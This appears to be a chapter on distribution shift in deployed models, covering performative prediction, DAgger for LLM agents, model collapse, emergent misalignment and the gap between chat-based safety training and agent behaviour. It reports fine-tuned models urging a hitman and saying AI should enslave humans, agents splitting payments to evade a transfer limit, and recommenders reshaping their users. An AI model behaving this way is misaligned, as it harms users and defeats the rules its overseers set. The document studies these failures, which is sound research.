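The changes discussed so far, such as a new scanner or an illness becoming rarer, mostly happen whether or not anyone uses the model. A deployed system can also change $Q$. Even a test sample from the right hospital and year may then reflect conditions that end once the system is deployed. Three kinds of feedback cause this, and each needs a different check.

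| What feeds back | Example | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions change the population | A congestion forecast sends traffic elsewhere | Leave a random share of cases out of any action based on the predictions, and compare outcomes |
| Actions change the agent's next inputs | A coding agent edits the wrong file, then works from its own edit | Compare the error rate on recorded expert runs with the rate on the agent's own runs |
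| Outputs return as training data | A chatbot's next version learns from web pages that the current one wrote | Trace where each example and label came from, and count the share that the system produced |

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Seldin gives the example of a link in a computer network. Past data can predict how congested the link will be, but if the operator uses the forecast to reroute traffic, the forecast becomes wrong. This can happen even if the model learned $P$ perfectly, because $P$ describes a network in which nobody acted on the forecasts.

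Accuracy is hard to interpret when a system changes its own data. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it gives 100 correct warnings and the drivers avoid 80 of the collisions, only 20 warnings appear to have been right, because the avoided collisions look like false alarms. The paper also cites a case where good accuracy would have been misleading. Pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk than other patients because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. A hospital that gave them less care because of that prediction would remove the reason for their low risk, and no test on the old records would reveal the danger.

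The network operator can exclude a random tenth of links from the rerouting and check how accurate the forecasts are on those links. The comparison is imperfect because traffic diverted from other links may move onto the excluded ones. A hospital can't withhold care from a random tenth of its pneumonia patients, so it has to find out what treatment the "low-risk" patients in its records were receiving.

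### When retraining settles

The usual response to a shift is to retrain on recent data. If the model causes the shift, retraining causes another one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse where this process leads. They treat the deployment distribution as a function of the model. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $Q_\theta$ for the distribution that results from using it, the performative risk is

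$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_\theta}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big].$$

In ordinary training, all candidate models face the same data. Here each candidate faces the data it would bring about, and two different models have a claim to be the best:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_{\theta_{\text{stable}}}}[\ell(Z;\theta)], \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim Q_\theta}[\ell(Z;\theta)].$$

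A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same calculation applies to bank loans. Suppose 70% of risky applicants and 30% of safe ones would default if the bank charged everyone the same interest. The bank charges more to people it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose each 10 points of predicted default risk above 50% adds one point to the actual default rate, and each 10 points below 50% subtracts one. The first model predicts 70% for the risky group, and the resulting interest rates raise the actual figure to 72%. A retrained model predicts 72%, which raises the actual figure to 72.2%. With further retraining, the prediction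 settles at about 72.2%, where it matches the default rate it causes.

The optimal model predicts 75% for the same group, but only 72.5% then default. With squared loss, its performative risk is 0.2000, slightly below the stable model's 0.2006. The optimal model's exaggerated predictions push both groups' default rates further from 50%, and the resulting drop in uncertainty reduces the loss by more than the 2.5-point error adds. So the model with the lowest risk is miscalibrated and causes more of the risky applicants to default. Minimising performative risk is a doubtful goal if the loss measures only accuracy.

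Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly the data respond. Perdomo and colleagues call the response $\varepsilon$-sensitive if moving the parameters by a distance $d$ moves the distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$. (They measure this with the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting probability times the distance it has to travel.) The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ in every direction, and its gradient must change at a rate of at most $\beta$. Then each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so retraining converges if

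$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

At the bank, the distance shrinks tenfold per round, so two or three rounds are enough. If it shrank by only a tenth per round, reducing it a hundredfold would take 44 rounds, or eleven years of quarterly retraining. Under a further condition on the loss, the stable and optimal models are also close to each other. But if any one of the three conditions fails, there are cases where retraining never converges. Neural networks generally fail the convexity condition, because their loss is not convex in their parameters.

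The network link can behave this way. Suppose the operator reroutes traffic whenever the forecast probability of congestion is at least 50%. Rerouting clears the link, and leaving traffic alone congests it. After a clear period, the retrained model predicts no congestion, so traffic returns and the link becomes congested. The next model then predicts congestion, and the operator reroutes traffic again. The cycle continues forever because no forecast is stable.

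*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the condition on the data by changing the method. It proves that any online algorithm with sublinear regret converges to performative stability, however the data respond to the model. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and "sublinear" means that the average regret per round goes to zero. Since the network link has no stable forecast, convergence there can only hold for an average over rounds. An algorithm that updates in small steps would end up forecasting about 50% while the link alternates between clear and congested, which is accurate on average but useless to the operator.

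### Recommenders that make their users easier to predict

The bank's optimal model lowered its loss by changing people's behaviour. Krueger and colleagues asked when ordinary training would find such a solution without anyone intending it. They use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a shift that an algorithm causes in its own inputs.

The simplest test has two random quantities to predict, both with mean zero, so the right prediction for each is zero. However, predicting more than 0.5 for one of them removes the randomness of the other at the next step. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now but can reduce later error by more. Plain gradient descent almost never exploited this, because it only reduces the current loss. Adding population-based training often changed this result. This method runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies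 of the best fifth, and varies their learning settings. Learners that had made later quantities easier to predict scored well and were copied.

The next experiment simulated a news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses the top article, and the user clicks on something. Seeing a topic raises that type of user's interest in it, and how often users return depends on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The experiment included 20 trials with population-based training, each with 20 learners, and 20 matched trials without it.

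Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused more shift than plain training above 60% accuracy and less below it, so a weak prototype could pass a check that a stronger version would fail.

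The simulation can't show how much real recommenders change their users, because the researchers built both effects into it. But it shows that the training method can greatly increase the shift while the performance measure stays the same. A company that keeps whichever version predicted clicks best last month is doing a similar selection by hand.

Krueger and colleagues also tried rotating the learners through copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had caused. This brought the behaviour close to the baseline in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. Avoiding population-based training is not a complete safeguard either. In another simple test, a standard reinforcement-learning method set to value only immediate reward still favoured the long-term strategy in three of five runs.

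### Why an agent's small errors add up

An agent can change its own data without influencing a population, because each action affects what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this for policies (rules for choosing actions) that learn by copying an expert. Such a policy trains on situations that the expert's actions led to, but in use it faces the situations that its own actions lead to.

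Suppose a learner makes an error on 0.1% of steps in situations like the expert's, each error costs 1, and a run has $T = 100$ steps. If the learner always returns to a familiar situation after an error, the expected cost is $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Now suppose that it never recovers, and that every step after the first error is also wrong. With $\epsilon$ for the error rate, the chance of having left familiar ground by step $t$ is at most $t\epsilon$, so

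$$\text{expected cost} \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} t\epsilon = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}\,\epsilon \le T^2\epsilon.$$

The final bound is 10, which is 100 times the cost with recovery (0.1). The exact expected cost in this scenario is about 4.9. Doubling the run to 200 steps raises the exact expected cost to 18.8, almost four times as much, while the cost with recovery doubles to 0.2.

The first thing to check should be whether the system's mistakes can be repaired, because the harm they do depends so heavily on this. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations and $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the bound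 is 0.5 if an expert could repair any mistake with an added loss of at most 5. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a database, $u$ is 100 and the bound is 10 again.

The quadratic bound also assumes the worst possible spread of errors across runs. An error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps means an average of 0.1 errors per run. That could mean one error in every tenth run, or ten errors in every hundredth run. In the second case, only 1% of runs reach unfamiliar states, so the worst-case cost is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ instead of 10. In general, if the learner would depart from the expert somewhere in a share $q$ of runs, the extra cost is at most $qT$. If the cost depends only on whether the whole task succeeds, the extra cost is at most $q$, regardless of the run's length.

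The learner can also estimate $q$ from demonstrations alone. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and training chooses among $M$ policies, one of which copies the expert exactly. A policy that departs from the expert in more than a share $q$ of runs matches all $n$ demonstrations with probability at most $(1-q)^n \le e^{-qn}$. So with 95% confidence, any policy that matches every demonstration has

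$$q \le \frac{\ln(20M)}{n}.$$

With a million candidate policies and 1,000 demonstrations, $q$ is at most 1.7%, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000. This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which assumes the error rate per step stays fixed as runs get longer. Here the number of demonstrations is fixed instead, and longer demonstrations contain more steps to match, so the error rate per step has to fall.

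The result depends on those assumptions. If the learner chooses a separate rule for each step, the number of candidates becomes $M^T$ and the bound again depends on the length of the run. If no candidate can copy the expert exactly, as when a small model imitates a large one, some error remains at each step no matter how many demonstrations there are. Then it helps to collect data from the learner's own runs.

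### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' method for doing so is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer records each situation with the expert's action.
2. The developer trains a policy on these records.
3. The policy performs the task itself. For every situation it gets into, the expert states what the right action would have been.
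4. The developer adds these new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, and the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

Early policies can be so bad that they reach situations no later policy will reach. To prevent this, the expert can control some of the steps at first and gradually hand them over to the policy.

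Like the 2026 result on retraining, the guarantee relies on low regret. Each policy is the best one for all the data so far, and under conditions on the loss, the policies do almost as well on average as the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of them must therefore do about that well in the situations it leads to. With unlimited data per round, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The guarantee is limited by how well the best single policy does. The method doesn't make mistakes easier to repair, so $u$ stays the same.

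### Language-model agents trained on their own runs

DAgger needs an expert to label thousands of situations that the learner's actions led to. For language-model agents, a larger model can be the expert. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to fix software bugs, using a 30-billion-parameter model as the teacher. Each turn in a run was randomly assigned to the student or the teacher, and the teacher's share fell over time. The teacher supplied the training label for every turn, including those the student took.

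They tested the results on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues:

| Training method | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's own successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Student's own runs, with the teacher scoring each token | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger, with mixed runs | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller model gained 4.4 points over imitation, and the larger model gained 6.4. If the scores were independent, the 95% margins of error would be about 5.6 and 5.7 points, so the smaller model's gain could be due to chance, while the larger model's slightly exceeds its margin. Since all methods faced the same tasks, a paired comparison would probably be more precise.

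A separate measurement supports the drift explanation. Li and colleagues let each 4B student run alone and measured how far its token probabilities differed from the teacher's in the situations it reached. With plain imitation, this divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger, it stayed near 0.10. This is the check in the table at the start of the section, applied during training.

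When training uses only the student's own runs, a weak student soon gets stuck and the expert then labels situations of little use. After 3,000 training samples, a model trained this way solved 13% of a 100-task subset, compared with 20% for DAgger. As a compromise, *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) has the student begin a run and the expert take over at a random turn, which shows the student how to recover from its mistakes. But the expert's actions produce the situations after the switch, so DAgger's guarantee no longer applies.

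*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) objects that DAgger assumes a reliable expert who can judge each situation in isolation. In a long task with tools, an early mistake may become clear only at the end, and the teacher makes mistakes too. The paper's method therefore uses the complete run to find the student's first error and trains from there. Li and colleagues' results suggest that step-by-step labels from an imperfect teacher can still help, at least where tests can later confirm whether a bug is fixed. Safety training may face the same drift if an agent's own steps lead it into situations the training did not cover.

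### Outputs that return as training data

The slowest feedback loop occurs when a system's outputs affect its next training set. In the earlier clinic example, 200 of 10,000 screened patients are ill, and the test catches 90% of those 200. If doctors investigate only patients with an alarm, they confirm 180 cases and record the 20 missed patients as healthy. On those records, the test appears to catch every ill patient, and a model retrained on them learns to classify patients like those 20 as healthy. More records of the same kind would reinforce the error. The clinic needs confirmed diagnoses for a random sample of patients without alarms.

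Generative models can supply the examples as well as the labels. Suppose a disease appears in one in 1,000 patient records. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance ($0.999^{1000}$) of containing no case of it. If a model trained on the sample generates 1,000 new records at the same expected frequencies, another model trains on those, and so on, the disease has about an 84% chance of vanishing by the tenth set. It can't come back, because every later model trains only on records without it.

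Models can get worse when they are trained on the output of earlier models, a problem called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. The later models got worse at predicting Wikipedia text. The decline was much smaller when every training set kept a random tenth of the original data.

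Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that developers seldom throw away old data. When they added each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing it, the models did not collapse. A simple case shows why. Let a model estimate an average from $n$ records with variance $\sigma^2$, then generate $n$ new records around its estimate with the same variance. If each generation learns only from the latest records, every round adds a fresh sampling error, and after $k$ rounds the estimate has variance $k\sigma^2/n$. If all records stay in the collection, the $k$-th batch makes up only $1/k$ of it, so its sampling error enters with weight $1/k$. The variance is then

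$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{k^2}\Big) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

After 100 rounds, replacing the data makes the variance 100 times as large, while keeping them makes it only 1.63 times as large. The generated records still add no information about the world, so the estimate never becomes better than it was after the first batch.

The reply is convincing for a developer who has the original data and can tell them apart from generated data. Web text is harder to separate because people may not have recorded which pages a model wrote. Old data also describe the old distribution. A spam filter that learns only from its 2020 messages and its own later decisions may avoid collapse and still miss this year's spam. Updating a deployed model therefore also requires fresh examples with labels that the model did not influence.

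## Judging a general-purpose model for a narrow job

Developers built the sepsis model and the congestion forecast for one purpose each. Many deployments now start from a general-purpose model, trained on broad data for many tasks, which a company then gives a single job such as reading invoices. The model can have a high error on invoices even if its average error across all kinds of data is low. The deployment can still look safe because the training data, drawn from across the internet, probably included invoices.

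### Why deployments are narrower than training

Developers usually build a specialised model by adapting a general one, because this costs less than training from scratch. The adapted model is then used on a small part of the range of data the original was trained on. Hardly anyone goes from narrow data to broad, since it would be hard to find data more varied than the internet. A gap between $P$ and $Q$ is therefore a normal result of how these systems are built, and it exists from the first day of use.

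Real inputs also arrive in order, while training examples are shuffled. An accounts department needs an answer about each invoice as it comes in, so it can't collect inputs and shuffle them first. Consecutive inputs come from the same company and often the same person, so they resemble each other in subject, wording and mistakes.

The company could avoid the narrowing by continuing to train and use the model on varied material, but this would defeat the purpose of the deployment, which is to have a cheap component that handles invoices the same way every time. This part of the argument is convincing for components inside larger software, but weaker for general chat assistants, which companies sell because they are flexible. Even there, each user brings a narrow set of requests, even when the provider's total traffic is broad.

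### How bad a slice can be when the average is good

One objection is that a narrow job lies inside the training distribution $P$, so a model that does well on $P$ should do well on the job. Invoices would be in the training data, unlike the Chinese traffic sign that a European car had never encountered.

To see how much this reasoning is worth, suppose the job makes up a share $w$ of $P$ and that its cases are exactly the ones $P$ would produce for it. Then $Q$ is $P$ restricted to the job. Let $R_{\text{rest}}$ be the risk on everything else. The overall risk is a weighted average:

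$$R_P = w\,R_Q + (1-w)\,R_{\text{rest}}.$$

Losses can't be negative, so the last term is at least zero, and

$$R_Q \le \frac{R_P}{w}.$$

The failure rate on the job can be at most the average failure rate divided by the job's share of $P$, and it reaches that bound if all the failures fall within the job. With an average failure rate of 0.1% and a job that makes up 1% of $P$, up to 10% of the job's cases can fail. If the job makes up 0.1%, all of them can. At 0.05%, the bound is 200%, which guarantees nothing. The model could get every invoice wrong and add only 0.05 percentage points to its average failure rate.

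The bound describes the worst case, and most jobs will do better. If $P$ consisted of 2,000 equally common jobs, an average failure rate of 0.1% would allow at most two of them to fail every time and at most 20 to fail in a tenth of cases or more. A job picked at random would very probably be fine. But companies don't pick jobs at random, and they often want help with unusual documents and in-house conventions, which a model has had few examples to learn from.

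The bound applies only if $P$ is the distribution on which someone measured the 0.1%, such as a broad test suite or a provider's overall traffic. The pretraining distribution won't do, because pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, not how often it misreads an invoice. A broad test also contains few cases from any one job. If a job makes up 0.05% of $P$, only about five of 10,000 test cases will come from it. If the model gets all five right, its true failure rate on that job could still be as high as 45% (at 95% confidence).

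Deployers usually can't find out how well the training data covered their job, because most developers of large models don't publish those data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives an example of how this can hide a model's weaknesses. OpenAI reported very good results for GPT-4 on programming problems from the Codeforces website and claimed that the test problems were not in the training data. An outside check later found that the model solved all ten of the pre-2021 problems it was tested on but none of the more recent ones, so anyone who deployed it on new problems would have been using it for the kind it failed to solve.

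All this assumes that the job's cases look the way they do in $P$. If the company's invoices use codes that appear nowhere else, those invoices lie outside the support of $P$, and even $R_P = 0$ would not limit the model's error on them.

### One deployment is one draw

A deployment also keeps constant some things that vary in a broad test. The system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), the tools and most of the users stay the same. If the model misinterprets one line of that prompt, the same error may affect every request. The company's thousands of requests will cover only one set of conditions, much as a long test at one hospital gives only one observation about hospitals.

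Suppose a provider has 1,000 customers with equal traffic and measures an average failure rate of 2%. Each of the following patterns gives that average, if the customers not counted in the first column have no failures:

| Customers with failures | Failure rate for each | Chance that 20 independent trial requests show no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 67% |
| 200 | 10% | 12% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |

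If failures are independent and the software can detect them, retrying once reduces the failure rate from 2% to 0.04%. If the model always fails for the same 20 customers, retrying doesn't help them.

Total failure is easy to notice, but the middle row can be more troublesome. A model might fail on every credit note, and credit notes might be a tenth of one customer's documents. Twenty requests from a week without credit notes would then show no failures, so the 12% in the table is too optimistic. The provider's average of 2% is accurate in every row, but a customer needs the rate for its own row.

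### Prompting, fine-tuning and distillation

Companies can narrow a general model in several ways, and the choice determines which earlier test results still apply.

| Method | What changes | Earlier tests of the general model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Every request now begins with the same instructions; the weights stay the same | Apply to the same model, but without these instructions |
| Fine-tuning (further training on examples of the job) | The model's weights | Apply to a different model, so the company has to repeat them |
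| Distillation (training a second, usually smaller model on the first one's answers) | The whole model | Describe only the model that supplied the answers |

With prompting, the risk lies in the changed inputs. If someone removes the prompt, the earlier behaviour returns.

Fine-tuning moves the training distribution closer to the job, which often improves accuracy on it. But the same weights produce all of the model's behaviour, so an update that improves invoice reading can also change how the model answers medical questions, and a test on invoices won't reveal that change.

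A distilled model is trained to match its teacher only on the inputs the developer chose. If the teacher refuses dangerous requests but the developer collected only its answers about invoices, the distillation data contain no refusals. The student's response to a dangerous request then depends on any earlier training and on how it extrapolates.

### Emergent misalignment

The clearest evidence that narrow fine-tuning can change behaviour elsewhere comes from an experiment first described in *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025). The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for help and the answer was code containing a security flaw, which the answer did not mention. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) added further experiments.

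On new coding tasks, the resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and its answers were surprising. Another copy of GPT-4o judged the answers for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. It advised a user who was tired of her husband to hire a hitman, and it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, and close to zero for weaker models.

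Fine-tuning on secure code did not make models broadly misaligned, so the coding format alone can't explain the effect. Fine-tuning on the same insecure code didn't cause it either when the user had explicitly asked for flaws, for example to teach a security class. This suggests that the model generalises from the apparent intention behind the code. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned either. The insecure-code models did, but they usually still refused such requests, so a standard refusal test could miss the problem.

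According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect also did not appear with in-context learning, which puts the examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Prompting was therefore the safer way to specialise the model, at least in these experiments.

A second dataset contained only numbers. Betley and colleagues had GPT-4o continue number sequences with a system prompt telling it to be "evil and misaligned", then removed that prompt and fine-tuned a model on the 14,927 sequences. Many contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, most often when the question had the same format as the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code raised their misalignment rates too, even for models that had seemed unaffected when asked the plain questions. A company that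 tests its fine-tuned model in an ordinary chat window may therefore find a lower rate of misaligned answers than the model will produce in the company's own software.

Stopping fine-tuning early is not an easy fix. The researchers tested an open model from Alibaba every ten steps and found no clear point at which it had learned the task but not the misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* None of their strong runs gave better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. They found, however, that a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predicted how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This could help testers choose questions, since the misalignment was broad but uneven.

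Base models, which have had only pretraining, also became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so safety training is at least not a necessary cause. These models answered everything with code, so the researchers had to put the questions inside a web application, which made it harder to tell a misaligned answer from ordinary insecure code.

A company that fine-tunes a model on clean data to read invoices has little reason to expect it to become malicious. The training data in these experiments were deliberately bad, and most of the datasets were at least partly synthetic. Other researchers whom Betley and colleagues cite found that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure to produce the effect, and that a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. The 20% is an average over questions that the researchers selected, so it doesn't estimate how often a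 customer would get a harmful answer, and Betley and colleagues accept that their tests may not predict harm in practice. The company still has reason to repeat general safety tests after fine-tuning, in the format its software uses, because good results on the narrow task did not rule out bad behaviour elsewhere.

### Equal test scores, different models

Even without bad data, two training runs can produce models that perform about the same on $P$ but differently on $Q$. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models with about the same held-out performance. Developers can't use the test score to choose between these models, so arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one they get.

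The bound above shows how much two models with the same average failure rate can differ on a narrow job. If the job makes up 0.05% of $P$ and both models have an average failure rate of 0.1%, one might never fail on the job while the other might always fail.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. On the standard ImageNet test, the classifiers had almost the same accuracy, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, so two standard deviations either way covers about 15% to 25%. A model's accuracy on the ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

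Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed only in the random starting point of their fine-tuning. Their AUROCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's test set was much smaller (287 images against 3,712), but a statistical test indicated that its size didn't easily explain the extra variation. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

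We would expect the shifts in earlier sections, such as a change of hospital or label definition, to harm every model trained on the same data in a similar way. Here, some of the models may work well, but the developer may be unable to tell which ones from the test on $P$.

Language models with nearly identical test scores can still behave differently. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models differed substantially in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about professions. So a company that repeats its fine-tuning next quarter, even with the same data and settings, should treat the result as a new model, because the old model's test results may not apply to it.

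### What broad training gets right

None of this means that a company should avoid general models. Broad training often makes a model more robust, and D'Amour and colleagues' own measurements include a striking example. They compared the 50 classifiers above with 30 larger ones called BiT, which had first trained on a collection of about 300 million images:

| Test | Trained on ImageNet only | Broad pretraining (BiT) |
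|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet images | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 55.5% |

BiT's advantage was 10 points on the standard test and 26 on ObjectNet. This came from a larger network as well as more data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Still, BiT is clearly the better choice for unfamiliar photographs.

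Training on broad data may help a model avoid shortcuts. A classifier that sees only X-rays from two hospitals can do well by recognising the hospital. That shortcut doesn't help distinguish boats from dogs, so a model trained on many tasks benefits more from features that work across them. However, narrow fine-tuning can bring shortcuts back, and broad pretraining did not remove underspecification. The standard deviation among the BiT models was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

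More recent work suggests that language models are broad partly because developers deliberately prepare them for particular tasks. *Large language models are general but not that general*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes developers building many simulated environments so that a model can practise a narrow set of tasks, such as using a web browser. These tasks make up a much larger share of training than of internet text, which helps a company that needs a model for one of them.

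General models are harder to compare when developers use what they know about evaluation tasks in training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) point out in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this practice is increasingly common. They don't consider it cheating, but it means a higher score can reflect more preparation for the test. That preparation helps a model read invoices only if the test involved a similar task.

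A narrow job is also much easier to test. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its invoices will fail. It can get that by testing 300 independent cases from the job, if none fails. If the job makes up 0.05% of a broad test, reaching the same conclusion from that test would require showing that $R_P$ is below 0.0005%, which would take about 600,000 broad cases without a single failure. So if the company can collect cases that represent the job, it can test on those and doesn't need the broad average, which is nearly worthless for a job this narrow.

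Whether narrowing helps or hurts depends mostly on whether anyone can list what the system will encounter. This is largely possible for an invoice reader that fills in six fields. A general model is then probably the best starting point, and testing it on a few hundred of the company's own invoices gives better evidence than any benchmark. If the same model can also pay the invoices and answer suppliers' emails, its inputs include anything a supplier chooses to write. The job is still a tiny share of $P$, but those invoices no longer cover it, and safety training that mostly used chats may not carry over to an agent that can move money.

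## Checking whether safety training covers the way the model is used

A general-purpose model gets much of its safe behaviour from post-training, in which developers reward good responses and penalise harmful ones. The distribution of situations in that training can differ from the deployment distribution $Q$. A company that lets an agent pay invoices relies on the safety training, so it needs to know whether that training included agents that could take similar actions.

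### Comparing training and use on four dimensions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a language model's answer about what it would do in a described situation is poor evidence of what an agent built on it will do. The agent is the same model inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it information, carries out its commands and stores its memory. They compare the two on inputs, outputs, interaction and internal processing. They then make the same comparison for safety training, because its standard methods rank two text answers to one short prompt. For the invoice agent, it might look like this:

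| Dimension | Chat-based safety training | Invoice agent in use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | One short message, often with the ethical problem in plain view | Long emails, attachments and tool results, where the fact that matters may be a single line |
| Outputs | A text answer | Payments and edits, which may look harmless one at a time and do harm together |
| Interaction | Usually one reply | Many steps, each depending on the results of earlier ones |
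| Internal processing | The model answers from the prompt alone | The scaffold makes the model plan and supplies notes from earlier sessions |

A large difference in any row means good behaviour in training is only indirect evidence of good behaviour in use. The agent may still behave well, but someone has to show that it does. Only the developer can fill in the middle column exactly, so a deployer should ask what share of the safety training involved tools, long documents and tasks with many steps.

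The table compares named features because nobody seems to have a good single number for how far $Q$ lies from the training data. A commenter on *Broadening the training set for alignment* reports asking researchers for a couple of years how to tell which inputs lie inside a language model's distribution, without getting a satisfactory answer. Comparing features is cruder than such a number would be, but people can do it and argue about the result.

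Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also collect evidence that the differences matter. Models that refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out when acting as agents. The most direct evidence comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who took a misaligned model and applied standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that the model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had worked.

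They call this evidence preliminary, and it doesn't show how large the difference usually is. They also doubt that adding one scaffold to the training would solve the problem, because other companies build their own scaffolds around a released model and the developer can't train on all of them.

### The same rule with and without tools

A simple experiment can hold the instructions fixed and change only whether the model can act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports such an experiment with a simulated bank. The rules banned both transfers above $1,000 and splitting larger payments to get around the limit. Two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, received the same prompts with and without a transfer tool.

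When asked to send $2,000 as an "internal correction", the model without tools refused and cited the limit, but with the tool it sent $1,000 twice. Across all prompts, Llama never broke the rules in text, but with tools it made or attempted a banned transfer in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. Mistral broke no rules on plain requests but made or attempted a banned transfer in 76% of ambiguous ones.

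Mistral's text responses broke the rules in 18% of cases for two types of prompt, although the abstract states that both models complied perfectly in text. The rate was the same with tools for one of those types, which described an emergency. The comparison also favours the chat setting, because a model that has no way to send money loses nothing by refusing. Two models and one banking task are too few to estimate how often other agents would fail, but they show that a model's ability to cite a rule is poor evidence that it will follow the rule as an agent.

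A model's safety can also depend on how many tasks it has already done in a session. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven open models 400 harmful requests in simulated tool environments, each preceded by 0 to 20 ordinary tasks. For every model, the share of harmful requests handled safely was higher after 20 tasks than at the start, by 9 to 52 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B acted safely on 6% of harmful requests at the start of a session, 39% after one ordinary task and 58% after 20.

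This fits poorly with a simple account in which agents get less safe as they move away from chat. The agents did worst when the harmful request came in the opening message, the position most like chat-based safety training. The ordinary requests in the history seemed to matter more than the agent's own replies, since replacing those replies with random text preserved most of the safety gains. Sun and colleagues also found that a linear boundary separated the models' internal states before safe responses from those before unsafe ones. As the number of earlier tasks grew, the internal state for the same harmful request moved towards the safe side.

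Longer sessions are not always safer. The earlier tasks in this experiment were harmless, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite attacks that succeed more often the longer an adversary talks to the model. An agent's own mistakes can also compound over a long run. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that is safe at one point in a session is safe throughout it.

### What Anthropic changed after Claude 4

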